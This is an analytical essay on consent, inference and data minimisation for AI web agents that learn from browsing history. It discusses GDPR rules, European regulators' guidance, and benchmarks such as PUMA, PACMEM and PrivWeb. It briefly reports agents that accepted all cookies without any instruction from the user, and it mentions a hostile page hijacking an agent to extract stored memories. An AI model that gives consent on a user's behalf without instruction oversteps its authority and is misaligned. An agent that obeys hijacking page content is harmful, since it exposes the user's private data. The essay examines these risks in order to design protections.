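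The argument depends on users understanding the controls, and neither company reports testing this in its help pages. A company could test it fairly easily by showing people ten sample visits, asking which memories they expect the browser to make, and comparing their answers with the memories it actually makes. A list of memories can also mislead users, since ChatGPT's memory page left out many of the details that ChatGPT revealed in Jarin and colleagues' tests.

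### Consent to inferences nobody has made yet

A more basic objection is that no opt-in screen could be good enough, because the user would be agreeing to conclusions the agent hasn't drawn yet.

1. Consent is valid only if the person is informed about what they are agreeing to.
2. Someone who lets an agent learn from their browsing agrees to the inferences it will make, as well as to its reading the pages.
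3. When the person agrees, nobody knows what those inferences will be.
4. Nobody can be informed about something that nobody knows.
5. Therefore, nobody can give informed consent to the inferences.

The third premise is hard to deny. Robin would not have guessed that a model could infer "is expecting a baby" from a cot blanket. Robin's ten entries can be combined into 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more, and a model might infer something from any of them. With 3,000 entries, no company could list the possible inferences in advance.

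The argument's first premise is wrong, at least as a claim about the law. The GDPR requires companies to explain who will use the data and for what purpose, not to predict each result. People can validly consent to medical tests without knowing the results. Similarly, Robin could agree to let the agent infer tastes in food without knowing which tastes it will find.

But a blood test looks for a limited number of things, while a model reading a browsing history has no fixed list. The patient also normally hears the result and decides what to do next, whereas the agent may act on the model's conclusion before the user has seen it. The objection is therefore a good argument against relying on a single click for every kind of inference and every later use, though it doesn't rule out consent to inference.

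The argument that Robin did not consent is strongest for sensitive inferences. If Mozilla's health filters let through a memory about Dr Hale, Robin can hardly have given explicit consent to it, because Mozilla had said it was trying to prevent such memories.

### Asking in stages

Companies could answer the objection by asking for permission at several points, when more is known.

| Stage | What Robin decides | Example |
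|---|---|---|
| Before learning | Which sites, dates and subjects the agent may learn from | Recipes and shopping from today, but no health or job sites |
| Before keeping a memory | Whether the inference is right and may stay | Robin changes "prefers vegan recipes" to "cooks vegan food for partner" |
| Before an unexpected or sensitive use | Whether this recipient may have this information | The agent asks before telling an insurer about Dr Hale |

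Medical and social research offers a precedent, since scientists often collect data before they know every question they will ask. In guidelines described by Europrivacy, the EDPB accepts "broad consent" in such cases if researchers add safeguards. Researchers can also ask again about each project once they know its purpose, which the EDPB calls "dynamic consent". The guidelines cover scientific research, so a company selling a shopping assistant can't simply rely on them. But they show that European regulators can accept consent given before every future use is known.

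Firefox does part of this. An icon under an answer shows which memories the assistant used, and the user can delete one or select "Retry without memories". But the icon appears only after Mozilla has sent the memories to another company's language model, so it makes mistakes easier to correct but doesn't count as permission. Robin could get a new answer without Dr Hale in it, but couldn't take back the first request.

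Asking for consent too often would also defeat its purpose. In an invented example, Robin gives the agent 15 tasks a week and it retrieves five memories for each. Asking about every memory would mean 75 questions a week, and Robin would soon approve them all without reading. If the agent asked only when information about health, work or family was about to reach a new recipient, there might be two questions a week. On the related law of automated decisions, CIANum notes that, after the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, a human has to have a real influence on a decision, and a purely formal approval doesn't count.

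A request for consent can itself disclose private information. If the agent asks "Remember that you see Dr Hale?" while the user's partner is looking at the screen, the partner learns that the user sees Dr Hale. It would be better for the agent to learn nothing about health and similar subjects unless the user has turned on learning for them.

Asking for consent in stages also can't cover inferences that the system never records. Only limiting which browsing history entries the agent can read would prevent those inferences.

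### Other people in the history

Robin's log contains information about a partner's diet, a father's diabetes, a neighbour's religion and a colleague's baby. None of these people agreed to let an agent learn from this information, and Robin can't consent for them.

The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do for purely personal or household reasons, so Robin may keep a list of the family's illnesses. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the list for Robin. If the company stores "father has diabetes", it holds health data about a man who has never used its product, and Robin's explicit consent doesn't cover him. The company may also have a duty to inform him, although the law makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. It probably has no way to contact him, and if it did, he could learn from the message that Robin's browser keeps notes on his health.

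Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many of the largest technology companies in the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026, warns that people who write to someone with an AI agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. The statement concerns email and direct messages, but a browser that learns from page content could pick up the same messages when its user opens a webmail site.

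A relative who uses Robin's computer is in a different position, because the history also records the relative's behaviour. Only Robin saw the opt-in screen. Opening an ordinary Firefox window wouldn't protect the relative, and the first memories may include visits the relative made weeks before Robin turned the feature on. If the relative had been reading about divorce, Robin might learn of it from the list of memories, so the privacy risk here comes from Robin.

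Companies could refuse to store facts about anyone other than the user, but the model would first have to recognise whom an entry concerns. The test strips example shows how difficult that is. A more practical rule would be to store only what the task requires and leave out the reason. The note "Reorder the same test strips to the second address" is enough for the next order and doesn't mention the father or diabetes.

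### When the agent accepts the cookies

When an agent visits a new site, a banner often asks to store cookies, and some of the agents that Ukani and colleagues tested accepted all cookies. Whether accepting is valid consent depends on whether it expresses what the user wants.

If Robin has told the agent to accept cookies on the recipe site, the agent's click probably counts as consent. The GDPR's introductory text mentions choosing technical settings as one way to consent, and an instruction to an agent resembles a setting. Consent is much more doubtful when the agent clicks "accept all" only because the banner is covering the recipe. Robin never expressed a wish, and the agent has no wishes that the law recognises, since, as CIANum notes, an AI system has no legal personality.

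The website's operator can't tell these cases apart. It must be able to prove that Robin consented, but its records contain only a click from Robin's browser. It may act in good faith and still lack valid consent, while its advertising partners track Robin on other sites. A broad instruction such as "deal with any pop-ups" doesn't establish consent either, because it doesn't specify which companies may track Robin or why.

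The agent should refuse consent by default, because Robin can accept later and has usually lost very little, whereas after a wrong acceptance the data may already have gone to dozens of companies. The agent should stop and ask when a site won't work without consent, and it should never give explicit consent to the use of health data without Robin's specific instruction.

The Commission's original proposal would have made this easier by requiring websites to respect an automatic browser signal, so that users could set their preference once and an agent could pass it on. The member states removed that requirement from their text. They kept a rule that users must be able to refuse with one click, and that a site must then wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, also reports the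 four-month wait. The wait may do little for an agent that starts each task in a fresh browser, because the site would have no record of the earlier refusal.

### What regulators have asked for

Several European regulators have commented on agents, mostly with warnings and general advice. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns in what it calls its "early thoughts" that developers may define an agent's purpose too broadly, because a general-purpose agent might need almost anything. Consent to a purpose as broad as "to help you with tasks online" would cover every entry in Robin's log. The ICO also warns that agents may infer sensitive data unintentionally and that personal assistants will concentrate a great deal of information in one place. It holds the organisations that develop or deploy agents responsible for complying with the law.

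In February 2026 Spain's regulator, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The AEPD asks organisations for clear rules on what an agent remembers and for how long, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The Dutch regulator warned in the same month about highly autonomous agents with broad access to a user's systems. In October the AEPD advised users not to give agents permanent authorisation and to check the agents' memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). This is sound advice, but it leaves users to do work that a product could do, for instance by letting each permission expire.

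CIANum's note, hosted on the website of the French data protection regulator (CNIL), makes the most concrete proposals. Users should be able to choose which data an agent can access, especially sensitive data, and which actions need their approval. For each task, they should be able to see what personal data the agent used, which outside services it contacted and in what order. The note also suggests separate memories for separate uses, so that Robin's agent could book a doctor without access to the job search. It acknowledges that nobody has tested how well these proposals would work as the technology changes, and asks the EDPB for recommendations specific to agents.

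Ireland's Data Protection Commission has obtained the most tangible result so far. Several companies that had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools have now committed not to. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR. Some companies have also made commitments on health and other sensitive data, and talks with others continue. The Commission's statement covers only training, so it doesn't settle whether a browser may keep a memory of Robin's appointments with Dr Hale, or what Robin would have to agree to first.

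## How much browsing history an agent needs

Even if Robin consents, a company isn't entitled to every page Robin visits. The GDPR also requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes an organisation uses it for. This principle, called data minimisation, applies whichever legal basis the organisation relies on.

The law requires a web agent's maker to justify what data the software collects, keeps, retrieves for a task and sends to anyone else. Limiting the data at one of these stages doesn't necessarily limit it at the others. For example, an agent might give its model only three memories per task while its maker stores a year of browsing.

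The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit, because a record with too little detail can mislead. Robin chose gift wrap for the cot blanket. If the software dropped that detail to store less data, it would keep a record of the purchase but lose the only sign that the blanket was for someone else.

### Needed for what

How much data is necessary depends on the purpose, and the company writes the purpose.

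| Stated purpose | Rows of Robin's log it could justify |
|---|---|
| Book Robin's usual doctor | 2 and 8 |
| Suggest recipes | 1, 3, 6 and 10 |
| Reopen any page Robin remembers visiting | All ten |
| Help Robin with tasks online | All ten, and whatever else Robin does on the web |

The GDPR requires purposes to be specified and explicit, which should rule out the last purpose. The third is harder to dismiss because it is specific and useful, yet still requires the whole browsing history. But the ordinary history on Robin's laptop already partly serves that purpose without a language model reading it.

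The GDPR's introductory text adds that an organisation should use personal data only if it couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. An agent can often ask the user instead. For example, it could ask Robin "Which doctor?" and get a two-word answer.

Some details aren't in the history at all. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 130 tasks for one invented user with 3,051 past events in 26 apps. The agent could infer some missing details from the history but could learn others only by asking the user. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the history contains the restaurant but not the time or the number of guests. In 58.5% of the tasks, the agent had to ask for at least one detail, which a longer history wouldn't have supplied. That share reflects how the researchers wrote the tasks, so real requests may differ. The best of seven agents,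 Claude Opus 5, fully succeeded on 47.7% of tasks and asked for only about 44% of the details it needed to ask for.

Ning and colleagues' scoring counts an agent's question as unnecessary if the browsing history could have answered it. That is a sensible measure of convenience, but under data minimisation, if Robin can easily answer the question, the maker has to explain why the agent needs months of browsing history instead. One explanation, which Yang and colleagues offer but don't test, is that people are generally unwilling to describe their tastes and that such descriptions soon go out of date. This seems more plausible for taste in films than for the name of a doctor.

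### What a smaller memory costs

Cai and colleagues varied how much of a shopper's record their PUMA agent received. They measured the amount in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The table gives the accuracy of the results.

| Memory in the model's input | Search | Recommendation | Review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.643 | 0.008 | 0.496 | 0.373 |
| 256 tokens | 0.651 | 0.019 | 0.530 | 0.391 |
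| 512 tokens | 0.648 | 0.032 | 0.531 | 0.395 |
| 768 tokens | 0.652 | 0.054 | 0.538 | 0.406 |

The shoppers' full histories averaged 9,270 tokens. The largest memory was about 8% of that length and the smallest about 3%, but the smallest provided more than half of the overall gain.

A developer could use such results to decide how much memory is necessary. Let S(k) be the score with k tokens, K the largest memory tested and δ the loss in quality that the developer will accept. The necessary amount is then

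k* = min {k : S(K) − S(k) ≤ δ}.

If the developer accepts an overall loss of 0.02, 256 tokens of memory are enough. If the limit is 0.01, the agent needs all 768, because the loss with 512 is 0.011. For search alone, the agent needs no memory under either limit. The GDPR doesn't specify this limit, δ, so someone has to decide how much worse a service may become to protect its users' privacy.

Recommendations improved most with a longer memory, partly because the recommendation function takes a list of product numbers, and a short memory contains fewer of them to choose from. If the shop's function accepted a description such as "unscented soap" instead, the agent might need less history.

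Cai and colleagues couldn't train PUMA with more than 768 tokens on their hardware, so they never tested it with full histories. Other agents in the same tests were given much more history but hardly benefited. Agents given up to 50 past purchases scored 0.356 or 0.357 overall, compared with 0.355 for an agent given none. RecMind, which was given up to 400 ratings and reviews, scored 0.359.

The researchers also looked separately at 139 shoppers with fewer than ten past entries. They attribute the lower scores on these shoppers' reviews to the lack of past reviews. However, the agent without memory also scored lower on this group's reviews (0.388, compared with 0.444 for all shoppers), so they may have been harder to imitate.

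Chatbot research shows a similar levelling off. *PersonaFactor* (2026) found that performance rose quickly with the first few items of a user's history and then flattened. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation* (2026), which used invented users, matched the results of full conversation histories with 5% of the text.

*Less Is Personal* (2026) proposes a stricter test of need, in which a user's record counts only for the benefit it adds over a similar record from someone else. By this standard, an agent wouldn't need the record of Robin buying a soap if a stranger's purchase of the same soap helped just as much. The paper also allows for requests that need no history.

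Most of these results concern what the model reads, not what the company stores. PUMA selected its 768 tokens from a complete record, and its maker couldn't safely delete the other 92% because nobody knows in advance which entries the next request will need. To find out what a company can delete, researchers have to remove part of the stored record.

### A short profile or a record of events

Yang and colleagues did this with PACMEM, which keeps factual memories of particular episodes and preference memories about habits. The table shows Gemini-3-Flash's success rate across single-site and multi-site tasks combined.

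| What the agent could use | Tasks that depend on a preference | Finding a page visited before |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of memory | 45.27% | 62.47% |
| Factual memories only | 37.52% | 56.79% |
| Preference memories only | 36.49% | 28.88% |
| Raw history only | 29.63% | 10.64% |

Without factual memories, the agent found past pages less than half as often, as expected, since a preference such as "likes crime novels" doesn't identify the novel someone looked at last Tuesday. More surprisingly, removing factual memories reduced performance on preferences slightly more than removing preference memories did. Factual memories include page addresses, which may have helped the agent reach the right site.

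In a separate comparison, a model read the whole history once and wrote a profile for the agent to use. On single-site tasks, this agent succeeded on 46.3% of preference requests, compared with 60.0% for PACMEM, and found only 10.8% of past pages, compared with 68.7%. A company that replaced the history with such a profile would therefore keep about three quarters of PACMEM's success rate on preferences, but only about a sixth on past pages.

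Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence for letting users write or correct their own profiles than for having a model summarise their browsing. With pre-execution access, replacing the history with a written profile raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 13% to 27% and o3's from 10% to 17%. But the researchers had generated the history from that profile, so the profile stated the user's preferences correctly from the start. A profile that a model wrote from Robin's log would probably include "prefers vegan recipes" by mistake.

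A profile can also contain more information than a task needs. The profiles in Kim and colleagues' benchmark cover demographic details and preferences in several areas of life. An agent that read one before booking a doctor's appointment could learn about the user's travel habits.

More history can make an agent perform worse. Yang and colleagues found that success fell with every method as the number of browsing sessions grew. With AWM, an older memory system, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate at finding past pages on a single site fell from 34.17% to 4.01%. The extra sessions seem to make the right entry harder to pick out, but deleting them could also remove the record of a page the agent later needs to find.

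Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 72.2% of single-site preference tasks when the researchers gave it only the relevant sessions, in raw form, and on 51.4% when it had to retrieve them itself. Each user in these tasks had about 31 sessions, and five to eight of them typically reflected any one habit. The researchers could pick out the relevant sessions because they knew the answers. No real system could do this perfectly, but better selection would improve both privacy and performance.

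A short profile therefore suits choices that rarely change and have a short answer, such as a doctor, a shoe size or an aisle seat. A record of events suits requests about something the user did, such as "open the bookkeeping advert I saved in April". A company could offer both by keeping the profile for as long as it is useful and the events for only a few weeks. People probably ask for recent pages more often than old ones, though none of these benchmarks measures that.

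If a company decides in advance which preferences to learn, it may not need a language model to read the history. Yang and colleagues tested a simple program that picked the user's most frequent choice. When it searched the whole history, it found the right preference in only 6.9% of single-site cases, because the most frequent clicks were on items such as search buttons and cookie banners. Once told which sessions to check and what type of preference to count, it was right in 86.0% of cases. A recipe site could similarly count uses of the "vegan" filter on Robin's own laptop. The history would then stay on the laptop, but the site would still make the same mistake about Robin.

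### What invented histories leave out

Yang and colleagues compared their invented histories with 443,652 sessions from real online shoppers. The median session had nine events in the invented data and eight in the real data, and 73.4% of invented sessions and 71.1% of real ones included a return to a page. However, they left one-click visits out of the real data because the invented sessions always had a purpose. The invented users' tastes also never changed.

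Real logs contain accidental clicks, errands for other people and abandoned interests, so a company could probably delete more of a real log without harming its service. But inferring habits from a few remaining entries would also be riskier, since two baby presents for colleagues could look like an interest in babies. Ning and colleagues include ten tasks in which the user's recent choices depart from an older pattern, such as a switch from window to aisle seats. The older entries are misleading in those tasks, though all ten concern the same invented person.

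Researchers would get better evidence if volunteers used an agent for their own tasks with different parts of their browsing history removed. The volunteers could also say whether they would rather have answered a question than have the agent use their history.

### PrivWeb

A web agent also collects personal data from the page it has open, such as the account number on a bank's website. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built an add-on that removes such data before the agent receives the page.

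The study began with interviews of 15 people in China, 14 of them men, who had all used agents that operate a screen. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or where it went. Screenshots worried them most. Some protected themselves by browsing in private mode, isolating the agent from the rest of their computer or giving it made-up data. They wanted control over important information but didn't want to supervise every step.

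When the agent requests a page, PrivWeb extracts the text from the page's elements and numbers each element. Qwen3-8B, a language model on the user's computer, then lists the elements that contain private information. PrivWeb deletes these from the page code or screenshot that the agent receives and highlights them on the user's screen for about three seconds.

PrivWeb hides any information it recognises as private unless the user allows its release. For financial information, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, it pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". For other information, including names, addresses and health, it doesn't interrupt, and the user can release the data from a side panel. On the clinic's page, an email address would trigger a prompt, but Robin's health information would not. Robin might well consider the health information more sensitive,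 although PrivWeb hides both by default.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues recorded agents carrying out 100 tasks with real accounts and labelled 2,189 private items by hand. Qwen3-8B detected them with an average accuracy of 75.4%. GPT-4o reached 82.1%, but using it would mean sending the unfiltered page to OpenAI. A smaller local model, Qwen3-4B, reached 58.9%. Qwen3-8B scored 100% on health information, but the rarest categories contained as few as ten items, so a perfect score may not be reliable. It scored 72.5% on identity numbers, which PrivWeb treats as highly sensitive. PrivWeb also can't detect text inside embedded PDFs or images.

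A second group of 14 people then compared three versions. One was the full add-on, another showed notices but gave no control, and the third had neither. Each person completed two tasks with each version and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Question | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise private items? | Measured against labels made by people | 75.4% on average |
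| Do users think it protects their personal information? | Ratings | Higher than for both other versions |
| Does it reduce their privacy concerns? | Ratings | More than the version with neither feature |
| Do they feel more in control? | Ratings | No significant difference |
| Does it take less mental effort? | Ratings | No significant difference |
| How much less personal data did the agent receive in these tasks? | None | No figure reported |

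The ratings support the claim that PrivWeb didn't noticeably add to cognitive effort, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that it "reduces cognitive effort". In interviews, 13 of the 14 participants preferred the full version, and several said that having control made them feel safer. Notices without control were more frustrating than the full version, and one participant said it would almost be better to hear nothing.

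Users can feel better protected than they are. Participants seldom corrected the items PrivWeb missed, partly because they assumed the agent needed that information. They were also fairly relaxed about sharing shopping histories, although Berke and colleagues' classifier inferred several sensitive traits from similar data.

PrivWeb can hide content on a page from the agent and the company behind it, but it doesn't filter memories the agent already has. Zhang and colleagues don't mention checking the page's address, so words in it such as "anxiety-and-mood" might still get through. Hiding information can also stall a task that needs it, and the user then has to decide whether to release it.

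The add-on also takes time. Qwen3-8B took an average of 6.42 seconds per page. Tasks averaged about 19 steps, so scanning a new page at every step would add about two minutes to a task.

### Running the whole agent on the device

PrivWeb keeps only the filter on the user's computer. If the agent's model also ran there, its maker wouldn't need to receive the pages or memories. Websites would still see what the agent typed and clicked, and anyone who could unlock the computer could still read the memories.

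This seems feasible for narrow jobs. Cai and colleagues' trained model has 7 billion parameters, about as many as PrivWeb's local model. It beat larger commercial models on their shopping tasks and took 2.8 seconds per task, compared with more than six. But it had to choose among only five functions, and the researchers trained it on powerful graphics cards.

Operating real websites is harder. With PACMEM on Yang and colleagues' single-site preference tasks, Qwen3.6-27B came within seven percentage points of Gemini-3-Flash, but Gemma 3, an open model with the same 27 billion parameters, succeeded only 41.48% of the time. Many laptops couldn't run either open model. Keeping everything local therefore means a less reliable agent, a more expensive computer or both.

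### Expiry dates

Before starting a task, the agent in *MemAgent* (Sakib, Barai and colleagues, 2025) asks the user for missing details, such as a parcel's weight and destination, and saves each answer as a short entry with an expiry date. It can reuse the entry for similar tasks until it expires.

In a pilot study with 15 people, saved answers cut the time users spent responding by 58%. When the saved answers expired, users had to answer the same questions again, and the time they spent responding rose almost to its original level.

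Sakib and colleagues also report that the agent needed 22.4% fewer conversation turns, down from 5.00 to 3.88. This result is for Gemini Pro on one group of tasks, when it had the memory and was also told to reason step by step. With the memory alone, Gemini Pro's turns rose to 5.34. GPT-4o's turns fell from 9.04 to 7.82 with the memory alone.

The researchers intended expiry to keep preferences current and didn't measure privacy. Expiry does limit what a thief, a hacker or the police could obtain later, but it leaves regular habits, which are often more revealing than the one-off events it removes. If Robin visits 50 pages a day, a year's log has 18,250 entries and a 30-day log has 1,500, or 92% fewer. The evidence of the cot blanket disappears after a month, but the evidence of Dr Hale remains because Robin's appointments are 28 days apart and each one renews it.

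A shorter browsing history would leave out Dr Hale, but the agent would then have to ask the user before booking the next appointment. Companies also have to delete the summaries, not just the events. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation* found that a compact summary could retain a preference the user had asked the system to forget, and concluded that the preference must be deleted from the stored history itself.

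### Retrieval limited by purpose

PUMA's filter limits retrieval to the fields that the current function needs. CIANum proposes separate memories for separate uses, which would go further. They would stop Robin's agent from mentioning Dr Hale to an insurer and reduce what a hostile page could extract, but they would fail if the agent misjudged the task's purpose. They also wouldn't protect the store from its owner or a thief.

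In Cai and colleagues' tests, filtering didn't make the agent worse. A GPT model scored 0.373 overall with PUMA's filtered memory and 0.356 with similar past purchases that weren't filtered. Filtering explains only part of the improvement, because some of it came from choosing the right function more often.

Strict separation would hinder other tasks. In 26.9% of Ning and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to apply a preference from one app in another. For example, an agent booking a restaurant might need to know about an allergy that appears only in the grocery orders. Robin could allow such exceptions individually, but would then have more settings to manage.

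### Differential privacy and encrypted processing

None of the studies of personalised web agents described here tested either technique, so their value for such agents is inferred.

Differential privacy adds randomness so that a system's output reveals little about the data behind it. In the version that protects a whole person, a system M must satisfy

P(M(D) = x) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) = x)

for any output x and any two people's histories, D and D′. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose ε is 1 and the agent names Dr Hale 90% of the time when it uses Robin's history. It would then have to name Dr Hale at least 0.9/e, or 33%, of the time when it used a stranger's history. An agent that did this would be useless for booking doctors. The technique suits statistics about many users, such as how often people correct a memory, much better than it suits one person's agent.

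Encrypted processing would let a server work on memories that its operator can't read, which could protect Robin from a curious employee or a demand for data held on the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system that encrypts data when a language model calls software tools, but they don't test it on browsing histories. Encryption usually makes computation slower, and it can't hide information from the recipient, since the clinic, for example, has to be able to read Robin's name.

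### The clinic visit at all four points

Suppose an agent's stated purpose is to book appointments with Robin's usual doctor on request. The table compares an agent that keeps everything with one that keeps only what it needs for this purpose.

| Point | Keeping everything | Keeping what the booking needs | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | Every click, and page addresses containing "anxiety-and-mood" | The doctor's name, the clinic's home page and the preferred time | The fact that Robin sees Dr Hale |
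| Kept | Both visits and a derived memory, for a year | One line, which expires three months after the last booking | That line, to anyone who can open the memory |
| Retrieved | For any request that resembles a medical one, including travel insurance | Only to book, change or cancel an appointment | That line, if a page hijacks the agent during a booking |
| Sent | Other memories to the model's provider, and perhaps symptoms to the clinic | Robin's name, contact details, doctor and time to the clinic, with "reason for visit" left empty | The booking, to the clinic and to the provider if the model isn't local |

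The second design has a practical problem on 5 March. Nobody knows yet that Robin will see Dr Hale again, so the software can't determine whether the visit is worth remembering. It could save the visit in case it proves useful, but the same reasoning would justify saving everything.

The agent could instead wait until Robin first types "book my usual doctor", then ask which doctor that is and offer to save the answer. It would then need no browsing history for this task. Robin would have to answer one question, but could leave out anything the booking didn't require.

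The saved answer would still be sensitive because it contains Dr Hale's name. Making the record smaller can't solve that, since the agent needs the name. Robin could have the agent store the name only on the laptop and ask before using it for anything except a booking.
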